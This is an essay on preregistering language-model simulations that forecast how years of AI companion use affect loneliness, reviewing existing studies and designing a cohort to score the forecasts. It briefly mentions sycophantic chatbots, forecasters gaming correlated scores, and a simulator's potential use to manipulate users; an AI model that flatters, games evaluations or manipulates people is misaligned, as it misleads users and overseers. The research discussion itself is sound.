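# Preregistering simulated forecasts of long-term AI companionship effects and scoring them against cohort studies

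## The case for recording simulated predictions before the results exist

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. Companies sell some chatbots for this purpose, including Replika and Character.AI, but people form similar attachments to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers want to know how years of use affect people, but most of the evidence so far covers weeks.

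The example question throughout is whether adults who talk to an AI companion every day are lonelier after three years than comparable adults who do not.

A prospective cohort study can answer the question, but slowly. Researchers enrol people before the outcome has occurred and measure them repeatedly afterwards. Each round of measurement is called a wave, and the loss of participants between waves is called attrition. In the example, researchers who enrol a cohort in 2027 would have the answer in 2030.

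The fast way to forecast long-term effects is to use a simulator, a system that generates the answers or behaviour of simulated people, usually with a language model. Each simulated person is called a simulated respondent, or a digital twin if the researcher builds it from one real person's survey answers or interviews. Perhaps in a few days, a researcher could write profiles for a thousand AI companion users, run each through three years of invented conversations and life events, and then give each a loneliness questionnaire.

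The output becomes a simulator forecast once it is stated as a dated, numerical prediction about real people. An invented example is that, at 36 months, daily users will score 4 points higher than matched non-users on a 100-point loneliness scale, with an 80 per cent chance that the difference lies between −1 and 9. The quantity being predicted, here the difference in scores, is the target quantity, and its definition must specify the population, comparison, outcome, time and analysis. Preregistration means putting the prediction and the analysis rules into a time-stamped record, public or sealed, before anyone sees the results. The prediction remains an unscored forecast until its resolution, when the cohort results are reported and someone can score it.

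### The argument

1. Nobody can reproduce in a laboratory the effects that build up over years of companion use.
2. Researchers already publish simulations of long companion relationships, and companies or regulators may act on them.
3. A simulator that matches published findings may only be recalling them from its training data.
4. So a clean test of a simulator needs predictions that somebody fixed before the outcomes existed.

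The claim about use is the easiest to support. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, ran simulated users through 30 days with a companion and offer the scores for product safety audits and evaluation standards. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a long relationship with a mental-health assistant and inserts a crisis at session 30, halfway through, when the user might trust the assistant enough to confide in it. The design also sets weights for how the user returns to the crisis later: .50 for recovery, in which the user reflects and commits to a next step such as seeing a therapist; .20 for disengaging in distress; .20 for a mixture of progress and hopelessness; and .10 for claiming to be fine while still showing distress. These weights are reasonable for testing an assistant, but they are assumptions, and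 the simulation could not reveal the error if real users disengaged twice as often.

### Trials, field studies and simulations

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare three ways of gathering long-term evidence about people and chatbots.

| Method | What it offers | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Random assignment isolates the effect of a particular chatbot behaviour; participants fill in validated questionnaires at set intervals | Participants drop out; people who know that researchers log their chats may behave differently; trials typically last weeks |
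| Field studies | Natural behaviour, at scale, across many tasks and kinds of people | Outside events confound the results, so they support no causal claims; companies hold most of the data; chats expose private matters |
| User simulations | Harmful trajectories without harm to anyone; risks that real use does not yet show; large synthetic datasets | Scenarios become unrealistic over long horizons; personas drift into stereotype; risks absent from the training data cannot appear |

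The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe ran for between three and twelve weeks. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which had 110 companion users talk to a study chatbot once a week for four weeks, also notes that realistic longitudinal data are scarce. A three-year trial would have to assign people at random to daily companionship, keep them using the companion, and keep the comparison group away from chatbots throughout. It would also be hard to justify if the researchers suspected that companions do harm. Such a trial is possible in principle, so the laboratory premise is a claim about cost and ethics, but I would be surprised if anyone ran one soon.

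Cohort studies share a weakness with other field studies, since lonely people may be the ones who take up AI companions. This matters less for scoring a forecast than for finding a cause, because the forecast is about the difference the cohort study will observe, whatever produces it. A simulator could therefore predict that difference correctly for the wrong reason.

Simulations are attractive mainly because they can project far into the future, but they are weakest over long horizons. According to Mitchell and colleagues, most current simulators cover only a few conversational sessions, and the scenarios become less realistic as the horizon lengthens. Elapsed time is particularly difficult to simulate. A user who mentions low mood ten times in one conversation may be exploring a subject, whereas ten mentions over ten weekly sessions may point to something more serious, yet the two transcripts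 contain about the same amount of text. A language model that tracks the text but not the time between sessions will confuse the two cases. It is an open question whether a three-year simulation resembles three years of anyone's life.

### The memorisation problem

Testing a simulator on published studies may not be a fair check, because its language model may have trained on them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls the condition for a fair check "No Training Leakage". To generalise from a model's accuracy on a sample of scenarios, the researcher must be sure that the model never trained on scenarios from the population the sample represents. In a review that the paper cites, only one of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects tested predictions on novel scenarios.

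Language models can produce humanlike results by recalling published studies. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, re-ran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment on three language models. In the original, several confederates give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. The models almost never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3 per cent of the time, while the other two still ignored the group. One of those two, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in 46.2 per cent of trials when the prompt also described it as agreeable. Its rate fell to 3.8 per cent when invented symbols replaced the lines, as expected if the model was recalling that specific experiment. This is one independent researcher's work, and Bose allows that naming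 an experiment may simply act as an instruction. Still, a simulator prompted about AI companions and loneliness may likewise reproduce what newspapers reported.

A faint memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a contaminated forecast as a blend:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × actual outcome

Here the outcome is 1 or 0, and *w* is the share of the leaked signal that the model has absorbed. The leak multiplies the squared error by (1 − *w*)². Suppose the model would, without the leak, give a 60 per cent chance that the three-year loneliness gap will exceed 3 points, and the gap does exceed 3 points. The squared error would be 0.16. If *w* is one half, the forecast rises to 80 per cent and the error falls to 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. Under this formula, the distortion is greatest where the outcome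 was surprising and the training data covered it well. A striking result about chatbots and loneliness would probably meet both conditions.

The finance study *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimated how strongly a model recalled each firm and period, then examined its forecasts of capital spending. The forecasts' apparent predictive effect rose by about 12 per cent with each standard deviation increase in recall. This relationship with recall disappeared for periods after the end of the model's training data.

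There is serious evidence that simulators can predict experimental results. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, used GPT-4 to simulate American respondents in 70 preregistered survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. The correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memorisation cannot fully explain why simulators do well. But the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects, and answering a survey prompt is very different from three years of daily companionship. The result makes long-range forecasts more worth testing, but it is little indication of whether they would pass.

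### Why the horizon matters

Simulated forecasts are harder to test once the cohort results have been published. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Its main finding, which appears in its title, is that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction. Any language model trained on text from after its publication may have learned that result, directly or through press coverage, so a one-year simulation from such a model no longer counts as an independent prediction of what this group reported.

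Using older models partly solves this problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model's release date is a hard limit on how recent its information can be, provided that nobody changes its instructions or lets it search the web. A developer's stated training cutoff is less reliable. They found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a presidential meeting in mid-November when a prompt hinted at a later cutoff, though they acknowledge that the answer could have been a guess. Researchers could therefore still test forecasts at one year by using a model released before the one-year study, but they would be testing an older simulator.

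For current simulators, the outcomes still unknown are those at two years and beyond. A simulator may use the one-year finding to forecast the three-year result, just as a human forecaster would. But that finding also provides a simple baseline forecast, that the one-year difference will still be there at three years. The simulator must beat this baseline to show any skill, which may well be hard.

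### Steinhardt's suggestion, and what nobody seems to have done

In his post *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (25 May 2026), Jacob Steinhardt called for both realistic simulation of AI's effects on people, so that evaluations can scale, and large-scale recruitment of human subjects, to establish ground truth and measure long-term effects.

In a comment, Steinhardt proposed using existing psychology, longitudinal studies and expert judgement to determine whether a given AI behaviour has a given psychological effect on people, and using simulation to measure how prone a particular system is to that behaviour. Longitudinal studies would then serve as a sanity check that the two answers combine as expected. The simulations would be short, and the simulated people would only need to be realistic enough to draw out the AI's usual behaviour. For long timespans, Steinhardt preferred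 data from real humans, and he pointed to an experiment that paid a random subset of Facebook users to stop using the site.

So his plan stops short of asking a simulator what happens to people after three years. Registered forecasts would show whether that caution is right, but they would also bring a risk that his plan mostly avoids. A commenter on *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people is also a good tool for affecting them. Steinhardt replied that an unscrupulous company could already optimise for short-term effects on its own users, so a simulation adds little. That reply doesn't apply to a simulator proven to predict three-year effects well, because no company can quickly run three-year experiments on its users.

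As of October 2026, there is no known simulator forecast registered against a cohort of AI companion users. A search of preprints found studies of such users but no forecast. The search did not cover registries such as the Open Science Framework, where a forecast could be registered without an accompanying paper.

### Three objections

Companion products change faster than cohorts report. By 2030, the chatbot someone befriended in 2027 may run on a different model or may have closed. These changes themselves affect people. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research in which Replika users reported intense loss when company policy or a technical change altered or ended the relationship. For a forecast about companion use as people actually live it, such disruption is part of the three years being predicted, and a simulator that leaves it out should lose points. This reasoning is much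 weaker for a forecast about one product, because a miss could result from a flaw in the simulator or from an update nobody foresaw, and only a cohort designed to record such changes could help separate the two.

Backtesting, which means asking a model to "predict" events that have already happened, takes far less time and effort and can be useful. Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage, comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, is uninformative, because four of five leading models failed it on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs. Yet they conclude that backtests remain usable if the analyst has either a known cutoff at which to look for a sudden jump in error or a second model known to be free of leakage. Both methods need many dated questions, and long-term research on AI companions has produced only a handful of results. *Automated reproducibility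 assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used a simpler screen. It gave a model a paper's reference and main claim without the data, asked for the effect size, and flagged any answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one. Backtests are worth running first, because a simulator that fails even with possible access to the answers can be dropped. A pass is much weaker evidence, and Paleka and colleagues still regard forecasting unresolved questions and then waiting as the gold standard.

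The hardest objection to answer is that one cohort provides very few independent tests. Loneliness, well-being and time with friends tend to change together, and a cohort measures them in the same people living through the same events. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit this kind of correlation in politics by guessing the winner of an election and basing every other prediction on that guess, which gives it an even chance of an excellent score. A simulator could do the same here by assuming that companions are harmful on every outcome. By the standard formula for correlated data, twenty forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information about average accuracy as two independent ones. Registering forecasts against several cohorts, in different countries and with different products, would help, as would having rival simulators forecast the same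 targets. Even with a single cohort, a confident forecast that misses badly is evidence against the simulator, although an accurate one may be luck.

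## What studies of AI users have found so far

Existing studies of AI users are the obvious starting point for a forecast of the three-year loneliness gap. Most of the effects researchers have measured are small. They usually report them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores on the 100-point loneliness scale have an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points, and the invented forecast of a 4-point gap is 0.2 SD.

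The longest studies cover about a year, and their participants chose whether to use a chatbot. Most of the randomised experiments lasted two to four weeks.

### A year of observation

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one wave, 979 completed all four. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 26 to 30 per cent of participants in each wave had used chatbots for social purposes. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people were probably much lighter users than someone who talks to an AI companion every day.

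Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. After their use increased, they tended to report still more isolation at the next wave. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They also asked about events such as breakups and relocations, which could affect both loneliness and chatbot use, but an observational study cannot rule out every such cause.

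The results on the single question suggest a loop in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness. A forecaster who extended that loop over three years could predict a steadily widening gap. However, Hedrih notes that average social use did not change significantly over the year, which is hard to reconcile with a strong loop. Some people may still have used chatbots more while others gave them up, leaving the average stable.

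*Living with AI Companions* studied a more committed group of users, on Character.AI. It measured three kinds of engagement: how far the chatbot had become part of daily life, how much people used it for companionship, and how much they disclosed to it. The direct associations between engagement at the start and well-being a year later were between −0.03 and −0.04, and none was statistically significant. The indirect associations, which ran through continued engagement at follow-up, were between −0.02 and −0.03 and were significant, though some only just.

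All of these coefficients are in SD units. For daily-life engagement, the direct and indirect parts add up to about −0.06, so a user who began one SD above average in engagement would score about 0.06 SD lower on well-being a year later than a user with average engagement and the same starting well-being. Half of this small difference comes from a path that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

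They also tested whether companions displace human contact. People who engaged more with chatbots at follow-up spent less time with others in person (coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02. But they asked about in-person time only in the second survey, alongside the follow-up measures of engagement and well-being, so chatbots may have reduced the time people spent with others, or people who were already seeing less of others may have turned to chatbots.

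The Character.AI study also had no comparison group of people who had never used a companion. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but nobody knows how non-users' answers would have changed over the same months. Nearly two thirds of the original participants also did not take the second survey.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of three other groups. They identified Replika users by the phrases "my Replika" or "my Rep", then compared each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. After matching on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, they had 1,984 Replika users. The comparison groups were people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice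 assistants, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

Software trained on posts from support forums estimated how much of each person's writing expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. Relative to the three comparison groups, loneliness language among Replika users rose by 63 to 106 per cent, and language about suicidal thoughts by 28 to 52 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also ran a regression that subtracts the comparison group's change from the Replika users' change. It gave increases of 0.44 to 0.58 for loneliness and 0.61 to 1.39 for suicidal thoughts, apparently in percentage points of a person's posts, which would make the absolute increases small.

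A first post in a Replika forum is a poor marker of first use. Someone may have used Replika happily for a year and joined the forum only when something went wrong. People who join a forum about companionship will probably also write more about their feelings there, even if those feelings haven't changed. There is also no clear way to convert a share of posts into points on a loneliness questionnaire. The Reddit study can therefore help in forecasting the direction of an effect, but is little help in forecasting its size.

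### Experiments lasting a few weeks

By far the largest experiment took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, assigned one group of adults to talk to an AI about personal matters at least once a day for 28 days, using any tool they liked, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a sample of 12,365. By the end, the people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and had more depressive feelings than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone, though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

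The published account broadly matches what the team registered in advance. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) named life satisfaction, loneliness and mood as primary outcomes, with solitary meals and meetings with friends among the secondary ones. The team planned for 10,000 participants, fewer than it later reported. Fréget and colleagues wrote that daily conversations might help people work through their concerns or might encourage rumination, and they called the expected direction of the effect ambiguous.

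The effects may still be very small. If 8,000 people finished, as planned, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. By the standard formula, any estimated effect above roughly 0.04 SD, which is less than one point on the illustrative loneliness scale, would reach conventional significance. Harm on every group of outcomes could therefore be so small that few individuals would notice it.

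The trial's design also leaves some doubt about what it tested. According to the registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), participants recorded their own compliance, and the researchers never saw the conversations. The control group had no daily task, and spending several minutes a day on one's worries might lower mood whether people describe them to a chatbot or write them in a notebook.

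An experiment in the United Kingdom gives this explanation some support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They assigned some to discuss emotional and personal topics and others to discuss British policy debates. The first group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the second, by 0.06 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). Both groups talked to an AI, so the difference came from the subject of the conversation.

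Kirk and colleagues mainly studied the effects of the chatbot's warmth. They used a steering vector, an adjustable change to a language model's internal activity, to make the chatbot seek a relationship with the user or hold back from one. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals make an effect much above 0.1 SD unlikely over four weeks.

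But the warm versions did change how people felt about the chatbot. Compared with the distant versions, they raised both sadness when conversations ended and the intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. People also found the warm versions more engaging, though the difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. None of this had harmed measured well-being by the end of the month, but people who want more contact with a chatbot may go on to use it more, and a three-year forecast would have to allow for that.

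Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness or time spent socialising with real people. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment could not compare chatbot use with no use. It was also too small to find effects of the size other researchers report. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more, although adjusting for people's starting scores would make it more sensitive.

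In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group had more in-person interactions. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The 14-day group's emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

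Few of these people were companion users; 84 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas, and some participants described going back to people for such help. If that is right, AI's effect on loneliness comes partly from its convenience, and people who don't use companions may experience it too. A cohort study that compares daily companion users with people who use ChatGPT for work would then miss some of the effect.

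The size of the result is uncertain for several reasons. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and a significant estimate much smaller than that is more likely than usual to be exaggerated. Participants knew which group they were in, and all of them had said they would give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which may have excluded the people most attached to it. The final survey reached 86 per cent of the 14-day group but only 74 per cent of the one-day group, though weighting the analysis for uneven dropout gave similar estimates. The larger difference at follow-up is harder to explain, because ChatGPT logs from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference in use between the groups by then.

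Zhao and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) as another case of limited change in well-being over a similar period. The effect described in its title, on how people experience interacting with others, could matter more over three years than a small change in mood over a few weeks.

The main evidence for a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the experiments, people felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the improvement was about as large as after talking to another person. A helpful but unempathetic chatbot had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. The benefit appeared again when people had such conversations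 daily for a week.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which first-year students texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a fellow student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell significantly among students with a human partner but not among those with the chatbot, although both groups sent eight to ten messages a day.

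### Where the results agree and where they clash

| Study | Duration | Comparison | Effect on loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes; a week of daily sessions | Less empathetic chatbots; a human partner | Better |
| Student experiment, as told by UBC News | 2 weeks | A human texting partner; a journal | No significant fall in loneliness with the chatbot |
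| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks, with follow-up 2 weeks later | One day without AI | AI use worse for loneliness; no significant effect on well-being |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other chatbot modes and topics | No significant effect on loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Distant chatbots; political topics | None detected for warmth; emotional topics slightly worse |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Usual behaviour | Worse |
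| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | None assigned; changes across four waves | Worse on one question; not significant on a broader measure |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About 12 months | Less engaged users | Slightly worse, through indirect paths only |
| Yuan and colleagues | A year before and a year after | Matched Reddit users | Worse, judged by language |

The most consistent finding is that AI use is associated with less time with other people. In randomised experiments, the French participants ate more dinners alone when they talked to AI every day, and the American participants saw more people when they stopped using it. The most engaged Character.AI users also spent the least time with others. A forecaster could reasonably be more confident that in-person contact will fall than that well-being will.

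The clearest conflict is between the benefit that De Freitas and colleagues found and the harm that the French trial found. Timing could explain much of it, because a person may feel less lonely just after a conversation but no less lonely, or lonelier, at the end of a month. Kirk and colleagues measured mood immediately before and after each session and found that warm chatbots improved it by about 2.5 points more than distant ones did. That advantage faded over the month and did not appear in the final questionnaires. If so, both results are correct, but only the French one has much bearing on a three-year forecast.

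Some of the other disagreements arise because the studies used different comparison groups. The "no effect" results from Fang and colleagues and from Kirk and colleagues come from comparing one style of chatbot with another. They are compatible with the French result, because every style might do slight harm compared with no chatbot at all. Similarly, the student experiment shows that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a human texting partner, but many lonely people have no such partner.

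The studies also cover different people. The French trial asked ordinary adults to have conversations that many would not have chosen. The Character.AI users had sought out their chatbots, and half had been using the platform for more than a year when the study began. Experiments on the general public will overstate the harm to real users if companions help those who choose them and irritate those who do not. They will understate it if the people who choose companions are also the most likely to withdraw from others. The results so far are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

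### From four weeks to three years

Short-term effects are a weak guide to long-term ones because nobody knows how they change over time. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 SD after two weeks. Suppose, generously, that daily companion use has an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. If that effect stays constant, it will still be 0.10 SD after three years. If it halves every three months as people adjust, almost nothing will be left by then. If it grows by 0.10 SD every two weeks, it will reach 7.8 SD, which is impossible on any real questionnaire. Any growth must therefore level off somewhere, but the experiments don't show where.

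Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but daily time spent on it made no difference. This could mean that the effects of AI build up over months and years, or equally that early adopters differ from later ones. In the Character.AI study, a quarter of the participants who returned after a year had stopped using the chatbots altogether, so for many people the exposure may end before any slow effect can develop.

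The year-long studies avoid most of this extrapolation, but self-selection is again a problem. They also cover a period when most people were new to this kind of chatbot. Over three years of use, a person may find a new partner, lose someone close to them or change jobs, and any of these could affect loneliness far more than a chatbot does.

A reasonable starting estimate is that companion use causes a small increase in loneliness, perhaps 0.05 to 0.15 SD, or 1 to 3 points on the illustrative scale, with zero well within the range of uncertainty. A cohort study could find a considerably wider gap, because lonely people turn to chatbots and matching will not remove all of that difference. A forecaster who predicts a 4-point gap is therefore assuming either that the effect grows after the first month or that a good part of the gap was there from the beginning, and it would be better to state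 which.

### Finding a cohort with results still to come

These studies have completed their planned measurements, so a forecast could be scored against one of them only if its researchers ran another wave. The Character.AI study recommends three or more waves for future work. Its first survey ran between September 2024 and September 2025, so a three-year wave would fall between September 2027 and September 2028. Only 439 people answered its second survey, which is a small group to follow further. Folk and Dunn's study offers a better base because 979 people answered every survey and the sample includes non-users.

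A follow-up survey of the French participants in early 2027 could show whether 28 days of assigned conversations still had any effect a year later. It would reveal little about years of continuous use, because both groups have been free to use AI as they like since the trial ended.

National household and youth panels are the other natural candidates, because they already survey the same people for many years. A panel is useful here only if it asks about companionship in particular, since a general question about AI use would mostly pick up people who use it for work or study. The number of daily users is also a constraint. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their experiment, 33 per cent of British adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. At that rate, a panel of 10,000 adults would contain about 400 daily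 users. Before any dropout, it could reliably detect a gap of about 0.14 SD between them and everyone else, which is near the top of the range that the experiments suggest. Before registering a forecast, a forecaster would need to find out when the next wave is due and confirm that it will include the companionship question and keep the loneliness question the same.

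## Designing the cohort and defining what is predicted

If no existing panel survey includes the right questions, researchers will have to build a cohort for the purpose. The cohort's design determines what the forecast is about. For example, "Daily users will be lonelier after three years" could refer to people who installed an app last week or people who have used one since 2023, and it could be true of only one group.

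### New users or established ones

Established users are much easier to recruit than new ones. *Living with AI Companions* accepted people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. Only 15.7 per cent had been on the platform for three months or less. The study therefore missed people who quit within the first month, whether because they felt worse or because they felt better and no longer needed the app.

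Epidemiologists call this prevalent user bias, a form of survivor bias. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-known example from hormone replacement therapy. An observational study found less heart disease among women already taking hormones than among women who were not. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among women assigned to start hormones. Other researchers then reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not, and found an increase similar to the trial's. The original comparison had missed many of the women whom the hormones had harmed.

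The remedy is to enrol people as they begin using a companion. Researchers set a look-back period of, say, 12 months and admit only people who used no companion during it and have started since. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data* plans a study of binge drinking in adolescents that similarly excludes those who report already drinking at lower levels.

Many new users will give up within weeks. Some will have started just after a breakup, when they were unusually lonely, and would have recovered anyway. If researchers match them with people who are always that lonely, they will wrongly attribute the recovery to the companion. People who start in 2027 may also differ from those who started in 2023. A separate group of established users is therefore still worth following, but it needs its own forecast, and pooling the two groups would make the result hard to interpret.

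### The comparison group

A comparison group that uses no AI would provide a clear contrast, but its members would be increasingly unusual. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments on first-time AI users to become harder as the number of non-users shrinks. Comparing companion users with people who use chatbots only for work would solve this recruitment problem. It might also reduce confounding, for the same reason that drug researchers often compare a drug with another drug rather than with no treatment. But it would hide any effect that companions share with ordinary assistants.

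A reasonable compromise is to compare daily companion users with adults who don't use chatbots for companionship but may use AI for other purposes, and to record that other use. Comparing twins would give a closer match. *Recreational Screen Use and Internalizing Problems from Preadolescence to Young Adulthood* used a co-twin design, which holds much of upbringing and genetics constant. But it would be hard to find enough pairs in which only one twin talks to a companion every day, so twins are better suited to a side study.

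### How many waves, and when

Two waves are too few to show whether loneliness or companion use changed first. A three-year cohort could reasonably measure people at enrolment and after 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. The early waves are close together because people are likely to change their habits most, or quit, in the first few months.

Every wave should ask the same questions. The Character.AI researchers asked people to choose one main purpose for using chatbots, then a year later to rate each purpose separately, which limits comparison of the answers. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a one-year follow-up of a five-week experiment, measured its main outcome only at the end, so its researchers could not check whether the people who dropped out already differed on that outcome at the start.

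Each survey wave also needs a narrow window. In the Character.AI study, the gap between surveys averaged 362.5 days with a standard deviation of 88 days, so "12 months" covered gaps from about nine months to well over a year.

### Measuring use

Self-reports of chatbot use are cheap to collect but often wrong. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10 per cent of screen-time reports fell within 5 per cent of the logged time. People also misjudge what they use AI for. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants described their habits before donating their chat histories, and only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent use.

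Random errors would mostly blur the results, but errors that depend on loneliness are worse because they can create or hide an association. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites evidence that people whose estimates were further from their logged use tended to be lonelier and more depressed. In *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*, adolescents' self-reported well-being had a correlation of −0.28 with the time they reported spending on social media and −0.06 with logged time. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* found a similar pattern in 495 adolescents: symptoms such as anxiety and low mood correlated with the time they recalled over the past year but not with the time their phones recorded. A simulator could match the result for one measure but not the other, so the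 forecast has to name the measure.

Usage logs have gaps too, since one company's records would miss conversations on other apps. Companies hold the best logs, so an independent cohort would need their cooperation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked answers from a pop-up survey to users' internal account identifiers, which let the researchers compare those answers with actual use.

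Otherwise, researchers can ask participants to donate their histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) gave Character.AI users a browser extension that exported their chats and let them remove sensitive passages before uploading. People who were single or who disclosed more to chatbots were more likely to donate, and people with higher well-being were less likely. Donors may differ less from non-donors elsewhere. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that people who donated their ChatGPT histories reported using it about as often as people who didn't, but a year of conversations with a romantic companion is much more private than most ChatGPT histories.

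A cohort study can identify daily users without collecting the text of their conversations. Software on each participant's device could send only the number of days they opened each app, and a short monthly questionnaire could ask what they used it for. This would probably lose fewer participants than collecting the text, but the study would have to rely on self-report for the purpose of each conversation.

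### Level, association and effect

A forecast about loneliness at 36 months can concern any of three quantities:

- The level is the average loneliness score of daily users.
- The association is the difference between that average and the comparison group's, before or after adjustment for other differences.
- The causal effect is the difference between daily users' average score and the average the same people would have had if they had never started.

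Researchers can observe the level and the association, but they must estimate the causal effect from a randomised experiment or from assumptions, because they cannot observe the same person both with and without a companion. The invented figures below show how a simulator can predict one of these quantities accurately and another inaccurately.

| | Daily users' average score | Gap from the comparison group | Effect of companion use |
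|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 46 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulator A | 56 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulator B | 46 | 8 | 1 |

Simulator A overestimates everyone's loneliness by 10 points, but this error cancels out when one group's score is subtracted from the other's. It also treats the whole four-point gap between the groups as an effect of the companion, although three of those points come from the kind of people who sign up. Simulator B correctly predicts the users' loneliness and the companion's effect, but underestimates loneliness in the comparison group.

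Real simulators make errors like these. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic survey data could match human averages but show different relationships between variables. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete the same questionnaires. The models reproduced the direction of the human relationships, but they also produced statistically significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. A companion simulator could similarly show chatbot use leading to fewer friends and then to loneliness when this does not happen in real users.

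The simulated employees also varied too little, which can inflate forecasts expressed in standard deviations. If real scores have an SD of 20 points and simulated scores an SD of 13, the same 2-point gap is 0.10 SD among real people and 0.15 SD in the simulation. Registering the forecast in points is therefore safer.

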